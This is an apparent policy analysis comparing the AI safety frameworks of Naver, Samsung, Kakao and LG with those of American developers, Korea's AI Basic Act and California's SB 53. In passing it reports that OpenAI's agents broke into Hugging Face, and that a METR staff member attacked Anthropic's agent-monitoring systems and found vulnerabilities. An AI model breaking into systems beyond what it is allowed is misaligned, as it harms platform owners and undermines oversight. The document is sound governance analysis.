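LG cited the Act as one reason for its move to risk-based project assessments, but has not shown the result. If LG measures risk by the Act's list of fields, a small project for a hospital could get a thorough assessment, while the next EXAONE model would get a light one because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one field. LG could prevent this by always placing its general-purpose models in the highest risk category.

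The Act has influenced Kakao less. In 2024, the company already required its affiliates to pass a checklist before releasing a service, and its recent work on agents goes beyond what the Act requires. Kakao's agreement with the Korean AI Safety Institute is an example. The Act gives the institute a legal basis, but none of its three sets of duties requires Kakao to submit a small model for testing before release.

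Samsung still pointed to its original framework in June 2026, five months after the Act took effect. This may be because the Act changes little for AI that runs on a phone. A feature that summarises messages is far too small to fall under Article 32 and isn't used in a sensitive field. Samsung must still notify users that the feature uses AI, but it can do so without rewriting its safety policy.

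### Did the Act push the frameworks towards services?

The AI Basic Act's incentives may explain the shift from catastrophic risks to service risks. Article 32 does not apply to any Korean model, and the Act's other duties concern products that people use. A company that planned its safety work around the Act would therefore spend most of its effort on services and have no legal reason to examine its models for extreme dangers.

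Naver's framework offers some support for this. Its most sensitive category comes from the Act, and its promises to users closely follow Article 31. The timing also fits, since Naver set up its AI Safety Center in March 2026 and published the new framework in July.

The ministry's narrow reading of the law makes it less likely that Articles 33 to 35 prompted Naver's nine-part list of risks. If hardly any Korean service is high-impact, those articles put almost as little pressure on Naver as Article 32 does. Of the three duties, only transparency clearly applies to AI Tab today, and a company can label a service without such a list. Naver could be preparing for stricter rules, particularly as it plans agents for specific fields, and the revised guidelines might bring some of those agents within the law. That would be sensible, but possible future rules are a weaker explanation than a duty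 that already applies.

The dates also weaken the explanation, because all four companies acted before the Act took effect. Naver began reviewing services against its ethics principles in 2022. Kakao's release checklist and LG's reviews of every project date from 2024, and Samsung published its framework for on-device AI in February 2025, almost a year before the Act took effect. The companies may have anticipated the law, but Naver, Kakao and Samsung also had an obvious reason to look at services, because they sell them.

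Naver's two other reasons, the spread of AI through its products and the use of several models at once, explain the change of focus better than the law does. When Naver uses an external model, it usually cannot inspect the training data or change the training, but it can test the finished service, add filters and limit what the service may do. Naver would therefore have needed a service-based framework even without the Act.

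Neither of those reasons explains why Naver stopped mentioning loss of control. The Act may have contributed by not covering HyperCLOVA X. If Article 32 had applied, Naver would have needed a process for assessing the model throughout its life, and would have found it hard to drop half of its model-level risks without replacing them. But the law did not require Naver to remove them, and the Frontier Commitments still gave it a reason to keep them. Naver had also sounded doubtful about loss of control in Korean-language statements as early as 2024.

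The Act therefore probably shaped the categories and wording of Naver's framework more than its basic direction. There is little evidence that it affected the other three companies. A lower compute threshold would better test the Act's influence. If the study group recommended 10^25 FLOP and the ministry adopted it, LG might soon have to assess a general-purpose model under Article 32, and its next accountability report would show whether the legal duty had brought catastrophic risks back into the company's regular safety work.

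## How the frameworks compare with those of US developers

Two organisations have compared Naver's 2024 framework with those of the leading American developers, and both placed Naver near the bottom. They also found large weaknesses in the American frameworks, and several of those frameworks have since changed.

### METR's nine elements

METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve companies. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, and the others are Naver, Cohere and G42. METR checked each company's policy for nine elements common in such policies. All twelve policies include three of them: measures against misuse after release, some form of accountability, and a plan to update the policy.

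Naver also has conditions for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations, for a total of five of the nine. It lacks capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and full capability elicitation. Elicitation means testing a model to bring out everything it can do, for example by removing its refusals first. Naver is the only one of the twelve with no commitment on weight security.

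Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Four US developers have fewer. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six and Nvidia five, the same number as Naver. Cohere has four. Like Naver, Nvidia has no capability thresholds. It also has no conditions for halting deployment.

METR's comparison came out seven months before Naver's 2026 framework and did not cover the documents of Samsung, Kakao or LG. The last four columns below are an independent reading of those documents under METR's headings, and METR might judge some entries differently. The table leaves out the three elements that all twelve companies have.

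| Element | Companies with it, of METR's 12 | Naver 2024 (METR) | Naver 2026 | Samsung | Kakao | LG AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weight security | 11 | No | No | No | General promise | Main models are public |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Implied at most | No | Partly, through a checklist | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No | No | No | No | No |
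| Full capability elicitation | 7 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation timing and frequency | 9 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, at release and update | Partly |

Naver's 2026 framework keeps the three elements not shown in the table. Naver promises safety measures, describes three layers of oversight, and adds newly discovered risks to its taxonomy. But the framework no longer has a clear condition for halting deployment, and it replaces the quarterly evaluation schedule with evaluations before and after launch at no stated interval. Under METR's headings, Naver has gone from five elements to three, or four if the new evaluation timing counts as a partial schedule.

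Samsung, Kakao and LG also describe safeguards and name the bodies responsible for them. Kakao and LG have revised their procedures since 2024, while Samsung still pointed to its original framework in June 2026. Kakao never signed the Frontier Commitments, but its release checklist is now closer to a condition for halting deployment than anything in Naver's or Samsung's current documents.

No Korean document has capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, or full elicitation (testing that brings out a model's real ability). A threshold is of little use without such testing, and a rule for halting development needs a threshold to trigger it. A Korean company that added only one of the three would therefore gain much less than the increase in its count of elements suggests.

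### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same twelve companies in much more detail for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

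| Dimension | Naver | Median | OpenAI | Anthropic | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 26% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 38% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 35% | 49% | 75% |
| Total | 10% | 18% | 33% | 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Only Cohere, with 8 per cent, scored lower than Naver overall. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, so even the best framework fell far short of the standard SaferAI would expect of a nuclear operator.

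On risk identification, Stelling and colleagues gave Naver some credit for covering loss of control and biochemical weapons. Naver lost marks for leaving out, without explanation, nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. It also had no process for discovering new kinds of risk and did not work out, step by step, how a risk could lead to harm.

Naver's score for analysis is low because it set no measurable warning signs for loss of control and only hinted at one for misuse. It promised to delay deployment until it had reduced the risk, but did not say how much reduction would be enough. On treatment, Naver described no security measures for its models and almost no specific safeguards.

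Naver did best on governance, where its 18 per cent beat Meta's 15 and Google DeepMind's 12. Half of that score comes from a single criterion, a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Naver scored 90 per cent on it, level with OpenAI and far ahead of everyone else. The criterion makes up half of the oversight category, which is a fifth of the governance dimension, so it contributed

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.09, or 9 of Naver's 18 percentage points.

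Naver's quarterly schedule also scored 90 per cent. By the same calculation from SaferAI's weights, it contributed about 4.5 of Naver's 8 points for risk treatment. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so two of the 65 criteria, those covering the board committee and the schedule, supplied about 3.4 of Naver's 10 points overall.

Naver scored far higher for evaluation frequency than OpenAI (0 per cent) and Google DeepMind (10 per cent), but it had no written standard for judging what a quarterly review found. This shows the limits of the scoring, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge measures whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed.

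The two studies also define an evaluation schedule differently. METR credits OpenAI with having one because OpenAI says at which stages it tests its models. SaferAI wants evaluation frequency to depend on both time and growth in training compute. It gave Naver a high score for combining a three-month interval with a trigger based on performance, but still wanted the trigger to be based on compute.

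SaferAI's ranking has other weaknesses. The scores depend on judgement and cover only what companies have written, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring. The reasons for Naver's scores are consistent with the text of its 2024 framework.

Naver's 2026 framework would probably score higher on some governance criteria. In 2024, Naver scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk management, and it now has the CRO and the AI Safety Center. The new framework would lose about one percentage point of the total score for dropping the quarterly schedule, and it would also score lower on coverage of catastrophic risks. The total might change little, even though the 2026 framework is a very different document.

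### A model that could help a novice towards a biological weapon

Totals like these don't show how a company would respond to a bad test result. Suppose a developer tests a new general-purpose chatbot before release and finds that it could give a novice meaningful help towards making a biological weapon.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, classes a model as "High" if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI cannot discount the help because other chatbots now offer it too.

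The process, as it appears in the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, runs as follows:

1. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the weights, it should also test how much further training could add.
2. Staff set out the model's abilities in one report and the planned safeguards in another.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and can recommend stronger ones.
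4. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI must not release the chatbot until the safeguards are sufficient, and it must protect the model with suitable security controls during development. It doesn't have to stop development unless the model reaches the higher "Critical" level, for example if it could help an expert create a dangerous new biological threat. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise its rules after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so these requirements may change.

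Anthropic's answer used to be just as definite. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a package of safeguards called ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Anthropic could deploy the model once the safeguards were in place. If it couldn't introduce them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

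Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, sets rules on publication, redaction and external review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. In the biological case, Anthropic would have to account for the danger in its reporting, but it no longer promises to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall short.

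According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so one company that stopped would fall behind while the others carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

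The argument is partly reasonable, since a pause by one company would do little good if a less careful rival released a similar model the next month. But it is weaker for biological weapons than for AI competition in general, because each additional model that helps novices gives them another chance to find one with weak safeguards, even if other such models already exist. The argument also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

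Among the Korean documents, Naver's 2024 framework is the closest to OpenAI's. Naver would withhold a general-purpose chatbot until it had added safeguards, nearly the same result as under OpenAI's framework. For a special-purpose system, Naver's matrix rules out deployment, which is stricter than OpenAI's High level.

The frameworks differ in what comes before and after that decision. Naver did not define how much help is too much, did not tell its testers to remove the model's refusals, and did not require extra security for the weights. Its framework gave teams a clear instruction for handling a danger they already knew about, but little help in finding one.

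| Document | Would the company's tests find the danger? | What the document then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 | Only if a team chose to look for it | Withhold the chatbot until safeguards work |
| Naver, 2026 | Only if a team read "life and physical safety" to include weapons | Set up safety measures before launch |
| Samsung | Only if evaluators put weapons on their list | Fix or replace the model, then test again |
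| Kakao | Perhaps, through the AI Safety Institute's tests | Respond to the risk; the service must pass the release checklist |
| LG AI Research | It would find failures to refuse, but not the underlying ability | Treat the answer as a failure and plan a fix |

Naver's 2026 framework would classify the chatbot as a general service with a broad scope, and it does not forbid launching it if it fails its safety evaluation.

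Samsung's developers would have to respond to the result and arrange a second assessment, but would not have to give up the model. Kakao's developers fill in the release checklist for a service, so a danger in the model might not appear on it. Kakao's agreement with the Korean AI Safety Institute makes such a danger more likely to be found, but doesn't determine what Kakao must do next.

LG has the most relevant risk categories, but its refusal tests would not measure the model's knowledge. OpenAI addresses this gap with an instruction to account for further training when a model's weights will be public. That instruction is relevant to LG because LG publishes the weights of its main models.

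The biggest difference between the American and Korean documents is therefore in testing. None of the Korean documents requires a test that would reliably reveal the danger. A Korean company that did discover it would probably not release the chatbot unchanged, whatever its framework required, because the legal and commercial damage could be enormous.

### How firm the American commitments are

A written threshold doesn't always stop a release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

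This is compatible with Version 2 of the framework, in which OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model only until it had specified suitable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised that wording because a company can specify a safeguard without showing that it works. They also pointed out that a model could reach a critical level during development before anyone detected it.

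The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI had to state publicly that its model had reached a dangerous level, and it gave the public a more restricted version than it gave selected testers. A Korean company with an equally capable model would have no level to declare, and outsiders would have no earlier statement to compare with its decision.

American companies have also weakened their rules. Stelling and colleagues give several examples from before Anthropic's change of February 2026:

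- Anthropic relaxed part of its ASL-3 security standard one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that required it.
- Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also removed a numerical measure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
- xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version. Its Grok 4 model had by then exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

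Several companies also judge a risk partly by what their competitors do. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models rivals have already released. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

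LG could defend K-EXAONE 2.0 the same way by pointing to DeepSeek's stronger open-weight model. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions partly address this problem because they require it to explain itself and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but LG has published no such conditions.

Naver's 2026 rewrite fits a wider pattern of companies revising their promises as their products and competitors change. It went further than most of these revisions because it removed the subject of catastrophic risk almost entirely. Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but both still publish documents about catastrophic risk.

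The thresholds that remain are hard to compare. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks do not link a capability to the harm it could cause, so the acceptable level of risk is only implied by the response. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a company can use this vagueness to justify a fast release while claiming the same standards as its competitors.

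*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes translating each company's wording into a numerical minimum standard, together with the evidence an auditor would need. Its calibrations are not final, but the method could suit Korean developers particularly well. They have no thresholds of their own to defend, so they could start from a shared minimum instead of inventing one.

Some American practice is also ahead on outside review. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Kakao's agreement with the Korean AI Safety Institute could lead to similar reviews of its models, but it does not cover Kakao's own monitoring.

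### California's penalties for broken promises

California has made some of these voluntary documents legally mandatory. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and checks whether its models have reached them. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

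In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to US$1 million per violation, Stelling and colleagues report. That is about 50 times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act, though still a small sum for a company like OpenAI. The more important difference is that California makes a company's published commitments enforceable, while in South Korea a company can break its framework without breaking the AI Basic Act, provided it meets the Act's own duties.

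Naver's quarterly reviews show how much this could matter. If a rule like California's had applied to Naver, and Naver had skipped all eight reviews due under its 2024 framework, the maximum fine could have been

8 × US$1 million = US$8 million,

assuming that each missed review counted as a violation. Naver could have replied that quarterly reviews were only a "goal". More usefully, a regulator would have had a reason to ask for the reviews, and it would now be clear whether Naver carried them out.

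Such a law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months. SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but a developer can still describe its approach to thresholds in very general terms. It is also unclear what would count as a violation, so the first cases will be important.

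A similar penalty in South Korea would therefore need a list of what a framework must contain. Without one, the law would punish a company like Naver for its relatively specific 2024 framework and reward it for its vaguer 2026 framework. If the list included thresholds, none of the current Korean frameworks would comply.

SB 53 would not apply to Korean developers at their present scale. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires a safety framework only from developers of such models with annual revenue above US$500 million. K-EXAONE 2.0 was probably trained with far fewer operations. An American developer with a model of the same size would also be exempt, so Korean companies are not treated more leniently on this point.

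### Do smaller models need lighter rules?

The best defence of the Korean documents is that a company with weaker models creates less danger, so it should not need the same rules as OpenAI. Testing for biological or cyber risks also requires scarce specialists, and work on unlikely disasters takes time away from addressing the bad advice and fraud that users face now.

Some measurements support this defence. K-EXAONE 2.0, LG's largest model, scored 68.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. That is slightly below the 72.5 that Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, 14 months before K-EXAONE 2.0. Kakao's models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters are much further from the frontier.

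American companies also test models in proportion to their risk. According to passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, Microsoft starts with a relatively simple check of any model that it expects to have frontier capabilities or that it trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only a model that shows such capabilities gets a deeper assessment for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Microsoft repeats the simple check at least every six months. Under Microsoft's criteria, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 might not need even the simple check.

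But the comparison with Claude Opus 4 also counts against the defence, because it shows that "behind the frontier" is a poor description of how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic needed its ASL-3 safeguards, which it linked to help with biological and similar weapons, for Claude Opus 4, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 now scores close to that model on a software test. The score doesn't show that K-EXAONE 2.0 knows as much about biology. The two companies may also have run the test differently, and its problems are public, so a later model may have trained on them.

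A model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how it compares with the most capable models of its time. OpenAI accounts for this by using 2021 tools as a fixed baseline. A model that trails the best by a year or more in 2026 can still be more capable than anything available when Naver and Samsung signed the Frontier Commitments in 2024. If a given level of help with biological weapons was unacceptable then, it is still unacceptable when a smaller developer's model reaches it later.

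The lag can also shrink quickly. LG's score on the same software test rose by almost 19 points in the roughly seven months between the first K-EXAONE and its successor. A Korean company can also narrow the lag by building on a stronger foreign open-weight model instead of training its own. If a company takes a year to write a framework, it could already have a model that needs one before the framework is finished.

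Naver and Samsung promised to set thresholds before their models reached them, which weakens the defence that their models are not yet dangerous enough to need thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, similarly requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached.

Proportionality does not explain all of Naver's low score from SaferAI either. Naver scored zero on naming a person responsible for each risk, setting out what to do in an incident, and protecting employees who raise concerns. None of these measures requires a laboratory, and their cost depends little on the size of the model.

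The defence is more convincing for testing than for thresholds. A small model that summarises messages on a Samsung phone does not need months of testing by biologists. But Samsung could state in a paragraph which abilities would stop it from releasing a model, explain why its current models are far from having them, and name the change in size or purpose that would require a new check. Kakao could do the same for its smallest models and rely on the AI Safety Institute for the larger ones.

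LG needs to do more, because K-EXAONE 2.0 is much larger and its weights are public. Like Microsoft, it could start with a short capability test, but it could set the trigger for further testing at a fixed level of ability instead of a large advance over the world's best models. If the model scored well below that level with its refusals removed, LG could publish the result and stop testing. If it scored close to that level, LG would have a reason to pay for the expensive tests before releasing the weights.
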